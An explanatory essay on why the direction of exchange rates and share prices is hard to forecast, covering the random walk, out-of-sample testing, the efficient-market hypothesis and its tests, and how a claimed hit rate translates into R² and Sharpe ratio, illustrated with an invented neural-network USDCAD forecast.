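# Why the direction of exchange rates and share prices is hard to forecast, and how to judge a claim to have done it

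## Prices, returns and direction: what is being forecast

An exchange rate is the price of one currency in units of another, and a share price is the price of a small part of a company. Both change all day while markets are open, and banks, investors, central banks and academic economists have long tried to predict them. Doubts that anyone can do so go back at least to 1900, when the French mathematician Louis Bachelier treated price movements as random in his thesis. Economists later took up the idea under the name "random walk". Exchange rates have proved especially hard to forecast. Rossi's survey *Exchange Rate Predictability* (2013) starts from Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff's 1983 finding that a random walk frequently forecasts exchange rates better than economic models do. Researchers still regularly claim to have done better, many of them now with neural networks (programs that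 learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal weights).

### Prices and returns

Currencies trade in pairs. Traders write each pair as two three-letter codes with the base currency first, and the quoted number is the price of one unit of the base currency in the other currency. For example, GBPUSD is the number of US dollars per British pound, and USDJPY is the number of yen per US dollar (Chaboud, Rime and Sushko, 2023, *The foreign exchange market*). USDCAD, the pair that matters most here, is therefore the price of a US dollar in Canadian dollars. When it rises, the US dollar has gained against the Canadian dollar.

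Forecasters mostly work with the return, which is the change in the logarithm of the price over a period:

return = ln(new price) − ln(old price)

For small moves, the log return is almost the same as the percentage change. Unlike percentage changes, log returns over successive months add up to the log return over the whole period, and they simply change sign when the exchange rate is quoted the other way round. If one currency doubles against another, the percentage changes are +100% for the first and −50% for the second, while the log returns are +69% and −69%.

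Here are five months of made-up USDCAD rates, along with the forecasts of an equally made-up model.

| End of month | USDCAD | Return | Direction | Forecast return | Direction call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3600 | | | | |
| 1 | 1.3641 | +0.30% | up | +0.50% | right |
| 2 | 1.3614 | −0.20% | down | −0.50% | right |
| 3 | 1.3669 | +0.40% | up | +0.50% | right |
| 4 | 1.3628 | −0.30% | down | −0.50% | right |
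| 5 | 1.3358 | −2.00% | down | +0.50% | wrong |

The five returns sum to −1.80%, which is the log change from 1.3600 to 1.3358. The direction is the sign of the return, up or down. The hit rate is the share of periods in which the forecast direction was right, here four out of five, or 80%. Many papers call it directional accuracy.

### Trading at those prices

The rates in the table are spot rates, which are prices for almost immediate exchange. Most spot trades settle two business days after the deal, though Osler and Wang (2012), in *The Microstructure of Currency Markets*, note that trades between the US and Canadian dollars take only one. In a forward contract, two parties agree today on the rate for an exchange at a later date.

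The forward rate is a poor guide to what anyone expects. It differs from the spot rate by roughly the gap between the two currencies' interest rates, since otherwise a trader could borrow in one currency, lend in the other and lock in a profit. Suppose one-year interest rates are 4% in the United States and 3% in Canada, and the spot rate is 1.3600 Canadian dollars per US dollar. The one-year forward rate should then be about 1.3600 × 1.03 ÷ 1.04, or 1.3469. A trader can therefore forecast the direction correctly and still lose money. If a trader who expects the US dollar to fall sells it forward at 1.3469, and the spot rate a year later is 1.3500, the dollar has fallen but is still worth more than the trader sold it for.

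Trading also costs money. A dealer quotes two prices, a lower one at which the dealer will buy and a higher one at which the dealer will sell. The dealer earns money from the gap between them, called the bid-ask spread. With quotes of 1.3598 and 1.3602 Canadian dollars per US dollar, somebody who buys US dollars and immediately sells them back loses 0.0004 Canadian dollars on each, about 3 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of one per cent).

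Spreads are narrow in liquid markets, where people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. The glossary to the IMF's *Risk and Resilience in the Global Foreign Exchange Market* (2025) treats the average spread as a reflection of liquidity and trading costs. Turnover, the total value of new deals, is a cruder measure. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, calls it "a rough proxy for market liquidity".

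Currencies have far higher turnover than anything else. Every three years central banks collect figures from their dealers and the BIS adds them up. Using the 2025 survey, Huang, Krohn and Sushko (2025), in *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage*, put turnover at 9.5 trillion dollars a day in April 2025, up 27% on 2022. Spot trades made up about 3 trillion, and the rest was forwards, options and swaps. April 2025 was unusual, and they attribute some 1.5 trillion of the total to trading around the US tariff announcements. Volumes do not seem to have dropped back since. Lambert (2026), in the trade-press article *FX Volume Rises Again*, added up surveys from seven national and regional committees for April 2026 and got 9.1 trillion dollars a day. If those centres kept their share of the market, the global figure would be above 11 trillion, an extrapolation that the next BIS survey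 will test.

The US dollar against the Canadian dollar was the fifth most traded currency pair, at 505 billion dollars a day, according to the preliminary count in the BIS's *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025). A forecaster of this pair therefore competes with many well-equipped traders who follow the same news and leave little of it unused. Chaboud and colleagues point out that major exchange rates routinely react to surprises in official economic data within milliseconds.

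### The random walk and the no-change forecast

A random walk is a series whose next change cannot be predicted from its past. For a price, the usual version is

next log price = current log price + drift + surprise

where the surprise averages zero and nothing in the price's history helps to guess it. The drift is the average change per period. If the drift is 0.1% a month, the best forecast for next month is today's price plus 0.1%. If the drift is zero, the best forecast is today's price, and this is the no-change forecast.

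A price will almost certainly move even when the forecast is for no change. The forecaster has no reason to expect a rise rather than a fall, and so guesses the middle value, zero. Decision-makers do use such forecasts. Rossi notes that the Federal Reserve staff's baseline forecasts, which American policymakers receive before their interest-rate meetings, typically hold the exchange rate constant.

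Osler and Wang describe exchange rates as well approximated by a random walk, and Rossi concludes that a random walk without drift is the hardest benchmark to beat. This is probably partly because it leaves nothing to estimate. Estimating the drift as the average of the five returns in the table gives −0.36% a month, and so a forecast that the US dollar will fall in month 6, almost entirely because of one bad month.

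### Level, return or direction

A model can forecast the level of the price ("1.3425 at the end of next month"), its return ("+0.5%") or only its direction ("up"). Anyone who knows today's price can turn a level into a return and a return into a direction, but they can't work out a return or a level from the direction alone, because it doesn't give the size of the change.

The choice of what to forecast affects how good a forecast looks. A forecast of the price level can look very accurate because next month's price is usually close to this month's. In the table, the no-change forecast misses the price by 0.4% or less in four months out of five, yet it contains no information about where the rate is going. Forecasting the return removes this advantage. Forecasting the direction also ignores the size of the move, so a correct call on a move of 0.2% counts as much as a correct call on a move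 of 2%.

The no-change forecast predicts a return of zero, which has no sign, so it has no hit rate. A claim to forecast direction therefore has to be compared with something else, such as a coin toss or a forecast that always predicts the same direction.

### In-sample and out-of-sample

Rossi sets out the standard way of testing a forecasting model with a deliberately simple example. Write *s* for the logarithm of the exchange rate, *f* for some fundamental (an economic quantity that theory connects to the exchange rate, say the difference between two countries' interest rates) and *h* for the number of periods ahead. The model and its benchmark are:

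model: expected value of (sₜ₊ₕ − sₜ) = β × fₜ

benchmark: expected value of (sₜ₊ₕ − sₜ) = 0

The benchmark is the random walk without drift. β has to be estimated from data, and if it is zero, the model is the same as the benchmark.

The in-sample approach uses the whole history at once. The researcher picks the β that makes the sum of squared errors over all the months as small as possible. This β equals the sum of each *f* times the return that followed it, divided by the sum of the squared *f*s. A statistical test then checks whether β is distinguishable from zero. Because zero is one of the values β can take, the best-fitting β does at least as well as the benchmark on the same months, even if *f* is pure noise. A significant β is evidence that the fundamental helped to explain exchange rates over the period, but it doesn't follow that anyone could have used it to forecast them at the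 time.

An out-of-sample test is meant to reproduce that person's position. With 240 monthly returns, each paired with the value of *f* one month earlier, the researcher estimates β from the first 120 pairs, forecasts the return for month 121, and records the error. The researcher then repeats this for each later month, re-estimating β in one of two common ways. A rolling window always uses the most recent 120 pairs, so the forecast for month 122 rests on pairs 2 to 121. This adapts faster if the relationship shifts over time. An expanding window (Rossi's term is recursive) keeps the old data, so the same forecast rests on pairs 1 to 121, which gives a less noisy β if the relationship is stable. Either method produces 120 forecasts, each made without using the return being forecast.

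Strictly, data are out-of-sample only if they played no part in building, fitting or choosing the model. Consider a researcher who runs the whole procedure on twenty different fundamentals and reports the one with the smallest errors. Each β was estimated only from data that came before the forecast, but the researcher used the last 120 months to choose the model, so those months are no longer out-of-sample for it.

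The usual summary of the errors is the root mean squared error: square each error, average the squares, and take the square root. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The model beats the benchmark if its figure is lower, and a further test is needed to judge whether the difference is more than luck. Many papers report the comparison as an out-of-sample R²:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (model's mean squared error ÷ benchmark's mean squared error)

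An out-of-sample R² of 2% means that the model's mean squared error was 2% lower than the benchmark's. Unlike in-sample R², it can be negative, which happens when the model's error is larger than the benchmark's.

The made-up model in the table does much worse. Its errors, ignoring signs, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.5 percentage points, which give a root mean squared error of 1.13%, compared with 0.94% for the no-change forecast. Its out-of-sample R² is about −47% despite a hit rate of 80%, because it got the direction of the four small moves right and the direction of the one large move wrong.

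The opposite can happen too. Suppose another model had forecast −0.1%, +0.1%, −0.1%, +0.1% and −1.0%. It would have called only one direction in five correctly, but its out-of-sample R² would be +62%. Five months are far too few to judge a real model, and real R² values are far smaller. But the arithmetic is the same over longer periods, so a hit rate alone is not enough to tell whether a model's return forecasts beat the no-change forecast.

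### A claim to judge

As an invented example, suppose a paper reports that a neural network forecast the monthly direction of the US dollar against the Canadian dollar for ten years and was correct in 70 of 120 months, a hit rate of 58.3%. Tossing a coin would give 60 correct calls on average.

The question is whether those ten extra months came from skill, chance or the way the researchers set up the test. Skill would mean that the network picked up a real regularity in the exchange rate, one with some prospect of lasting. Chance becomes much more likely if the researchers tried many networks and wrote up the best one. The setup of the test could also have produced a good score without any foresight. Perhaps the US dollar rose in 70 of the 120 months and the network always answered "up", or perhaps some of its inputs included figures that nobody had at the time. The hit rate would be 58.3%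 in every one of these cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

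## The efficient-market hypothesis and its tests on share prices

The invented claim of 70 correct months out of 120 would be easier to believe if other people had often managed something similar. Most of the evidence on whether they have comes from share prices, which economists have tested for longer and in more ways than exchange rates. Those tests examine the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can use that information to earn more than a fair reward for risk.

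### Early evidence

The evidence for the efficient-market hypothesis came before the theory. Bachelier assumed that a speculator's expected profit is zero, and *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) credits him with first stating and testing the random walk. Other researchers ignored his thesis for about sixty years.

Alfred Cowles, who had run an investment advisory business, tested the published predictions of professional forecasters in *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1933). He followed about 7,500 share recommendations that sixteen financial services made between 1928 and mid-1932. On average, they did worse than the average share by 1.43% a year. Cowles also checked 26 years of forecasts by William Peter Hamilton, the editor of the *Wall Street Journal*. Hamilton announced 90 changes in the outlook for the market, and 45 of them proved correct.

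In 1953 the British statistician Maurice Kendall studied weekly changes in 19 indices of British industrial shares, along with cotton and wheat prices, and found that past changes were almost no help in predicting the next one. Kendall wrote that it was "almost as if once a week the Demon of Chance drew a random number" and added it to the price. According to Fama, Kendall expected economists to generally reject this idea.

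### Samuelson's proof

In 1965 the American economist Paul Samuelson showed that random-looking changes are what well-informed trading should produce. The argument in Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (reprinted in 2015) takes only a few lines in its simplest form. Take a futures contract, which is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. Let S be the price of wheat on the delivery date, and let Eₜ[S] be its expected value given everything that traders know on day t. Suppose that competition between traders keeps the futures price P equal to this expected value:

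Pₜ = Eₜ[S], and one day later Pₜ₊₁ = Eₜ₊₁[S]

The price that traders on day t should expect for the next day is then

Eₜ[Pₜ₊₁] = Eₜ[Eₜ₊₁[S]] = Eₜ[S] = Pₜ

so the expected price change is zero. The middle step uses the law of iterated expectations: today's best guess of tomorrow's best guess is just today's best guess. If traders expected to raise their estimate tomorrow, they would have reason to raise it now.

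Suppose wheat will sell for 140 if there is a drought and 100 if there isn't, and traders think each is equally likely. The futures price is 120. A weather report next week will either raise the chance of drought to 75%, which takes the price to 130, or lower it to 25%, which takes the price to 110. The two reports must be equally likely, since otherwise today's estimate of 50% would be wrong. Traders therefore know that the price will move by 10 next week, but not in which direction.

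Economists call a series like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its current value. The proof assumes that the price equals the expected value, and only evidence can show whether real traders bring that about. It is plausible that they do, because anyone who believes a price is too low has a motive to buy, and buying pushes the price up. Samuelson also extended the result to prices with a constant average percentage gain. This extension is needed for shares because their owners want a reward for waiting and bearing risk.

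### Fama's three forms

Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, reviewed this work in 1970. He sorted tests of efficiency by the information a trader might use, as his colleague Harry Roberts had suggested. In the weak form of the hypothesis, nobody can systematically beat the market using past prices. The semi-strong form extends this to all public information, such as company accounts and news. The strong form covers private information too, so even a company director could not profit from inside knowledge.

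Fama tested the weak form on the 30 shares of the Dow Jones Industrial Average from about the end of 1957 to September 1962, with between 1,200 and 1,700 daily returns for each. He measured serial correlation, the correlation between one day's return and the next day's. It averaged 0.026 across the 30 shares and was statistically significant for 11 of them. With so many observations, though, even a correlation of 0.06 is significant, and it explains only 0.36% of the variation in the next day's return. He also counted runs, which are unbroken sequences of moves in the same direction. For 26 of the 30 shares there were fewer runs than chance would produce, so moves tended to continue, but the average shortfall was only 3%.

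Filter rules test whether a trader could profit from this slight persistence. A trader with a 1% filter buys after the price has risen 1%, holds until it has fallen 1% from its later peak, then sells and bets on a fall until it has risen 1% from its low. Sidney Alexander tried filters from 1% to 50% on share indices from 1897 to 1959, and Fama and Marshall Blume tried them on the Dow shares. Before trading costs, the smallest filters earned more than simply holding the shares. But they trade so often that even the fees of a member of the New York Stock Exchange, about 0.1% for a purchase and a sale, eliminated the advantage.

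The usual test of the semi-strong form is the event study, which Fama introduced with Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll in 1969. The researcher estimates how a share normally moves with the market, using data from before an announcement. The difference between the share's actual return and this normal return is its abnormal return. Averaging abnormal returns across many companies cancels out most of the unrelated news. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the background paper to the economics Nobel prize that Fama shared with Lars Peter Hansen and Robert Shiller, reproduces an example in which 88 American companies announced that they would start paying dividends. Their shares gained about 5% around the day of the announcement, with no significant abnormal return in the rest of the period from twelve trading days before it to twelve trading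 days after.

Most event studies have found that share prices adjust quickly to public news. The best-known exception is the drift after earnings announcements, when shares keep moving in the direction of the surprise for some time. Hardly anyone defends the strong form, which holds that prices reflect even private information, as literally true. If it were, insider-trading laws would be largely pointless.

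### What does not follow

Even if the hypothesis is true, a price can turn out to be far off, because it is the best guess at the time. In the wheat example, the price today is 120, although everybody knows that wheat will end up at 100 or 140.

Volatility can be predictable. Fama noted in 1970 that large daily price changes tend to follow other large ones, while the direction of the later change looks random. Correctly forecasting a turbulent week is therefore not evidence that a model can forecast whether prices will rise or fall.

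Market efficiency doesn't require expected returns to be zero or constant. In his later memoir *My Life in Finance*, Fama calls the random walk too strong a prediction. Efficiency implies only that returns don't differ predictably from the reward that investors require for time and risk. Shares carry such a reward, so they rise more often than they fall, and somebody who predicts "up" every month will usually be right more than half the time. The reward may also be higher in a recession, when investors are nervous. If so, returns would be partly predictable even in an efficient market.

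### The joint hypothesis problem

Every test of efficiency depends on a model of the fair reward for risk. Without one, a researcher can't tell whether a strategy earns more than that reward. Fama pointed this out in 1970, and economists now call it the joint hypothesis problem.

Suppose the shares of small companies have returned 11% a year on average, but the standard model, the capital asset pricing model, predicts 8%. In this model, a share's expected return depends only on how strongly the share moves with the market as a whole. Investors may have neglected small companies and left their shares too cheap, in which case the market was inefficient. Or small companies may be risky in a way the model leaves out, such as being likely to fail in a recession, and the extra 3 percentage points are a fair reward. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* explains that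 evidence against market efficiency and the model together doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

A mistake about the fair reward matters least over short periods. An expected return of 8% a year is only about 0.03% per trading day, while shares commonly move by about 1% a day, so the mistake hardly affects a daily test. Over several years it can decide the result. The problem also means that a failure to find predictability does not prove efficiency, and Rossi gives the same warning about the random walk's success in currencies.

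A few tests of the hypothesis need no pricing model, because two assets that pay exactly the same amounts should cost the same. Researchers have found exceptions, including the shares of Royal Dutch Shell, which traded at different prices in the United States and the Netherlands, and companies that the stock market valued at less than their stake in an internet subsidiary. These prices were plainly wrong, but obstacles to trading limited how much anyone could earn from them.

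### Why markets cannot be perfectly efficient

The hypothesis also has a logical difficulty. Finding information costs money, and people pay for it because they expect to profit. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit by paying for it, so nobody would. But then prices would not reflect the information, and it would be worth buying again.

In 1980 Grossman and Stiglitz turned this into a model in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. The return on a risky asset has two parts, one that traders can pay to learn and one that nobody can know in advance. Traders who pay buy more of the asset when the news is good, which raises its price. Those who don't pay see only the price, and they cannot infer the news from it exactly. The supply of the asset also varies at random, so a high price may just mean that supply is low. Traders switch between paying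 and not paying until the two choices are equally attractive.

At that point the price hides a definite share of the knowable information, as long as some traders pay and others don't:

share hidden = (e²ᵃᶜ − 1) ÷ n

Here *c* is the cost of the information, *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* is the variance of the knowable part of the return divided by the variance of the unknowable part. The share hidden is one minus the squared correlation between the price and the knowable part. If *n* is 0.1 and *a* × *c* is 0.01, about 20% of the information is hidden. Halving the cost cuts that to about 10%. The formula doesn't include the amount of random variation in supply. More variation makes the price less informative, but it also makes private information more profitable, so more traders pay for it. In this model the two effects cancel out exactly.

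Grossman and Stiglitz wrote that they wanted to "redefine the Efficient Markets notion, not destroy it". Fama had already conceded that the hypothesis was extreme and that nobody should expect it to be literally true. In practice, some predictability should remain, and the profit from it should roughly cover the cost of finding it. A trader with faster data or a better research team may well earn a return on them. It is much harder to see why a large profit would remain from training a neural network on free daily exchange rates, which anybody can do.

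### Why a method that works stops working

Allan Timmermann and Clive Granger, in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* (2004), added that forecasters change what they forecast. Suppose that shares reliably rise on the last day of each month. Traders who notice will buy the day before, which makes the rise come a day earlier. Others will then buy earlier still, until the pattern has spread out and disappeared. Timmermann and Granger therefore expected stable patterns not to last once enough investors had found them.

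They also argued that whether a market is efficient depends on the forecasting methods and search techniques available at the time. A modern neural network may find a pattern in share returns from the 1980s, but no trader could have run that network then, so the result is weak evidence that the market was inefficient at the time. It is even weaker evidence that the pattern will continue.

In *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (2004), Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, compares groups of investors, such as pension funds, market makers and hedge funds, to species competing for food. He argues that a market's efficiency depends on how many groups compete, how much profit is available and how quickly they adapt. Strategies become less profitable when too many investors use them, and can become profitable again when those investors go bust or leave. Lo measured the serial correlation of monthly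 American share returns in five-year windows going back to 1871. It rose and fell over the decades instead of shrinking steadily towards zero, and by this measure the market was more efficient in parts of the 1950s than in the early 1990s. Lo's hypothesis fits this record well, but it is hard to refute because it would fit almost any history of rising and falling predictability.

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured the decline. They collected 97 characteristics that academic papers had linked to higher or lower returns, such as a company's recent share performance. For each one, they built a portfolio that bought the shares with high predicted returns and bet against those with low ones. They then compared the portfolios' returns over three periods: the years covered by the original paper's data, the years between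 the end of that data and publication, and the years after publication.

Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A portfolio that had earned 1% a month in the original data would have earned about 0.74% and then about 0.42%. The first fall happened before most traders could have read the paper, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the upper limit on the effect of lucky findings in the original data. They use the further fall to estimate the effect of traders learning from the research. More of the return remained after publication in shares that are costly to trade. The portfolios were built by ranking shares against each other, not by forecasting the direction of the whole market.

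### Weekly returns and the variance ratio

The most influential rejection of the random walk for shares came from Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*. Their test starts from the fact that if successive returns are uncorrelated, their variances add up. The variance of two-week returns should be twice the variance of one-week returns, and the variance of four-week returns should be four times as large. The variance ratio compares the actual figure with this prediction:

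variance ratio = variance of q-week returns ÷ (q × variance of one-week returns)

Lo and MacKinlay's variance ratio is the variance of returns over several weeks divided by the variance of one-week returns times the number of weeks. The ratio is 1 for a random walk. For two-week returns, it is approximately 1 plus the correlation between one week's return and the next. Moves tend to continue if the ratio is above 1 and to reverse if it is below 1. Lo and MacKinlay designed their test so that changing volatility, which can occur in an efficient market, would not cause a false rejection of the random walk.

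Lo and MacKinlay applied the variance-ratio test to 1,216 weeks of American share returns from September 1962 to December 1985. In an index that weighted every share equally, the correlation between successive weeks was 0.30. The variance of two-week returns was therefore about 2.6 times the one-week variance, instead of the two times expected if weekly returns were uncorrelated. The correlation implies that last week's return explained about 9% of the variation in this week's, which is very large by the standards of the field.

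It would have been difficult to earn much from the correlation Lo and MacKinlay found between one week's index return and the next. The index gave tiny companies as much weight as huge ones, and small companies' shares were largely responsible for the result. Rarely traded shares react late to news, which by itself makes an index look predictable, but Lo and MacKinlay calculated that this couldn't explain all of the correlation. The correlation was generally negative for individual shares, so the index can only have been predictable because some shares tended to move a week before others. To exploit this, a trader would have had to buy and sell shares in many small companies every week at wide bid-ask spreads.

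Yilmaz (2005), in *Market Liquidity, Capitalization and the Random Walk Behavior of Stock Prices*, also ran variance-ratio tests in moving windows from 1962 to 2003. Prices came closer to a random walk as companies grew larger and their shares more liquid, though this relationship weakened over time. The major currency pairs are far more liquid than small shares, so on this evidence, looking for simple patterns in their past returns seems unpromising.

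Lo and MacKinlay cautioned that rejecting the random walk does not mean rejecting market efficiency, because expected returns may vary even in an efficient market.

### Shiller's objection

Robert Shiller made the best-known case that share prices are wrong. A share is worth the dividends it will pay, discounted because money later is worth less than money now. Let P* be the discounted value of the dividends that a company went on to pay, which people can work out only with hindsight. If the price P is the market's best forecast of P*, then

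P* = P + forecast error

The forecast error must be uncorrelated with the price P, or traders could have improved their forecast by looking at the price. The variance of P* therefore equals the variance of P plus the variance of the error, so P should vary less than P*. Similarly, a sensible forecast of tomorrow's temperature varies less from day to day than the temperature does.

In 1981 Shiller compared American share prices from 1871 to 1979 with the discounted value of subsequent dividends, after removing long-run growth from both. The discounted value was fairly smooth, while prices swung widely around it. He concluded that share prices moved too much for news about dividends to explain.

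The first objections were statistical. In 1986, Terry Marsh and Robert Merton, and separately Allan Kleidon, pointed out that comparing variances can mislead unless prices and dividends vary around a stable level or trend. John Campbell and Shiller responded in 1987 with a test that does not require such a level or trend, and it again rejected the model.

In the more important reply, economists accept Shiller's finding but dispute what it means. Shiller assumed a constant discount rate. If investors require a higher return in bad times, prices will fall in bad times even if dividend forecasts don't change. Cochrane (2013) cites his 1991 proof that tests of excess volatility are equivalent to regressions that forecast returns. When a price is high compared with dividends, either faster dividend growth or lower returns must follow. If dividends don't grow enough, the high price must predict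 low returns. Excess volatility and predictable long-run returns are therefore the same fact, and the joint hypothesis problem applies to both. Shiller interprets the swings as waves of optimism and pessimism, while Fama and Cochrane interpret them as changes in the reward for risk.

They disagree much less about short-term forecasting. If Shiller is right, and a market that is 30% too high will return to its proper level over five years, this lowers returns by a little under half a percentage point a month, which is hard to notice when the market often moves by 4% or 5% in a month. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2013* (2013) summarises the prizewinners' work as finding that nobody can predict share and bond prices over days or weeks, but that it is quite possible to foresee their broad course over three to five years.

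### Predicting the market premium

The evidence for that second half comes largely from regressions on the whole history of returns. In one well-known set, the ratio of dividends to prices explains 15% of the variation in the following year's share returns above the riskless rate, and 60% of the variation over five years. These figures are in-sample, and fifty years of data contain only ten separate five-year periods. The dividend-price ratio also changes slowly, which can bias such regressions.

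In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008), Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal tested whether an investor could have used this kind of relationship to predict the market premium, which is the return on the share market above the riskless rate. For each of the variables that economists had proposed as predictors, they ran an out-of-sample test with an expanding window, using the average premium up to the date of each forecast as the benchmark. Most of the variables predicted less accurately than this average. Much of their earlier success came from the oil-shock years of 1973 to 1975, and they predicted poorly for the following thirty years.

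Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the 2008 study with data to the end of 2021, testing its 17 variables and 29 more from 26 later papers. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the remainder did poorly out-of-sample. A small number still performed reasonably well.

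The results below illustrate instability in the predictors. They are selected from an earlier draft of *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, which uses data to 2020. The coefficient measures how strongly each variable predicted returns in each half of the data.

| Predictor | Coefficient, first half | Coefficient, second half | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
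|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.14% | −0.12% |
| Factor built from many book-to-market ratios | 1.08 | 0.48 | 3.79% | −2.21% |
| Consumption relative to wealth | 2.64 | −0.54 | 0.17% | −11.57% |
| Short selling of shares | 0.06 | −0.39 | 0.41% | +0.74% |
| Investment relative to capital | −2.17 | −0.93 | 3.90% | +2.26% |
| Accruals in company accounts | 4.70 | 7.16 | 12.82% | +16.68% |

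Out-of-sample R² is negative in 38 of the 54 rows of the full list, where some variables appear more than once. The book-to-market factor has one of the better in-sample results among the monthly predictors, but it would still have forecast worse than the historical average. The coefficient on consumption relative to wealth changed sign between the two halves of the sample. The large figure for accruals rests on few forecasts because the data are annual, and a search through dozens of variables is likely to produce a few good scores by chance. Investment relative to capital is more convincing, because its coefficient kept its sign and it was significant both in-sample and out-of-sample. These results all come from simple regressions, and economists dispute whether much more complex models do better.

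### Short-lived predictability

A regression with one fixed coefficient could miss a relationship that holds only some of the time. In *Pockets of Predictability* (2023), Leland Farmer, Lawrence Schmidt and Allan Timmermann looked for such relationships between daily American share returns and four familiar predictors: the dividend-price ratio, the short-term interest rate, the gap between long and short interest rates, and recent volatility. They let each coefficient change over time by giving nearby days more weight in the estimate. They found short periods in which a variable predicted returns, separated by long periods in which it didn't.

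Changes in the reward for risk explained little of the pattern. Farmer and colleagues preferred a model in which investors are slow to update their beliefs about companies' future cash flows, so prices adjust slowly. If they are right, Welch and Goyal's average results are compatible with real but temporary opportunities, much as Lo would expect.

The evidence for this is weaker than it first appeared. Forecasts of random data also have good stretches, so the test is whether a forecaster could have recognised a pocket early enough to use the rest of it. Nusret Cakici and colleagues later replicated the study and reported that its code did not follow the paper's method, which was meant to use only past data. When they corrected the code, most of the out-of-sample predictability disappeared.

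Even if pockets of predictability exist, they would do little to make the invented claim plausible. Suppose the network had a real edge in 24 of its 120 months and was no better than a coin toss in the other 96. It would get about 48 of those 96 right, so to reach 70 it would have to be right in about 22 of the 24.

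## How much a given hit rate is worth

Funds report returns and academic papers usually report an out-of-sample R², so comparing a claimed hit rate with their results requires converting it to one of those measures first. The result depends on whether the forecaster is right more often about large moves than about small ones, which the hit rate alone doesn't measure.

### From hit rate to R²

Here p is the hit rate, σ is the standard deviation of returns and E|r| is the average size of a move in either direction. If returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, E|r| is about 0.80σ.

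The most cautious assumption is equal skill on all moves: whether the forecaster is right has nothing to do with the size of the move. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, works from this assumption. Suppose the average move is 0.40% and the hit rate is 55%. After a call of "up", the return averages +0.40% in 55% of cases and −0.40% in the other 45%, so the expected return is only 0.04%. In general it is (2p − 1) × E|r|, and a forecast of exactly this size has the smallest mean squared error. The share by which it cuts the squared error of the no-change forecast is

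R² = (2p − 1)² × (E|r|)² ÷ σ²

For normally distributed returns, this is 0.64 × (2p − 1)². Real returns include more extreme moves, which makes the average move smaller relative to the standard deviation. Zhang estimated a multiplier of 0.55 for daily returns on the S&P 500 index of American shares and 0.48 for the Dow Jones index.

Alternatively, suppose that each forecast shifts the average of the next return by a constant amount m in the forecast direction, and that the rest of the return is normal with standard deviation σ. The forecaster is then right more often about large moves, which matter most, than about small ones. For small m, the hit rate p is about 1/2 + 0.40 × m/σ. Solving for m/σ and squaring gives an R² of about 1.57 × (2p − 1)².

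The most favourable assumption of the three is that forecasts and returns are jointly normal. The forecasts then vary in size, and the larger ones are right more often. Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the CZAR Loss*, derive the hit rate for this case:

p = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π

where ρ is the correlation between forecast and return. If the forecasts have the right scale, R² is ρ², or about 2.47 × (2p − 1)² when ρ is small.

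| Hit rate | R² with equal skill on all moves | R² with a constant shift in the mean | R² with forecast and return jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 55% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 58.3% (the invented claim) | 1.8% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 9.9% |

A forecast can therefore have a modest hit rate and an R² close to zero. According to a review that Zhang cites, hit rates in financial forecasting studies typically lie between 55% and 60%. Pfeffer and colleagues put the out-of-sample R² of machine-learning models for returns at a few per cent at most, which is roughly consistent with the table.

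The table assumes that the forecasts are the right size, and the R² can be negative if they are too large. In the example above the right size was 0.04%, a tenth of a typical move. Forecasts that are k times the right size multiply the R² by k(2 − k), so it falls to zero when they are twice the right size and is negative beyond that. Zhang simulated this by generating up-and-down calls of known accuracy for long histories of the two share indices. When each forecast was about as large as a typical move, R² was often negative at modest hit rates. If returns are normally distributed and the hit rate is the same for large and small moves, a forecaster who always predicts a full-sized move needs a hit rate above 75% to get a positive R². Even correctly scaled forecasts sometimes had a negative R² in the simulations by chance.

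Random noise in the forecasts has a similar effect. In the model that Pfeffer and colleagues use, a forecaster whose noise has half the standard deviation of returns needs a hit rate of 58.3%, the same as in the invented claim, to match the no-change forecast on squared error. In one of their simulations, a model with real information and an expected hit rate of about 56% had a mean squared error 7% higher than a forecast of zero every time. They are promoting a replacement for squared error, but this part of their argument is algebra and doesn't depend on whether the replacement is any good.

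So a negative R² doesn't refute a claimed hit rate. An R² far above the values in the right-hand column is more suspicious, because the forecasts would have to be larger when they are going to be right. Zhang also simulated forecasts like that, and notes that real forecasters rarely have the information to make them.

### From hit rate to Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the riskless rate divided by the standard deviation of the return, usually per year. If a trader bets the same amount each period, buying on "up" and selling on "down", and the hit rate p is the same for large and small moves, the average gain is (2p − 1) × E|r|. The standard deviation is very nearly σ, so the Sharpe ratio per period is about 0.80 × (2p − 1). If the forecast instead shifts the mean return by a constant amount, the ratio is about 1.25 × (2p − 1), and it is the same if forecasts and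 returns are jointly normal. Over a year of N periods, the average gain grows N-fold but the standard deviation grows only by √N, so the annual Sharpe ratio is the ratio per period times √N.

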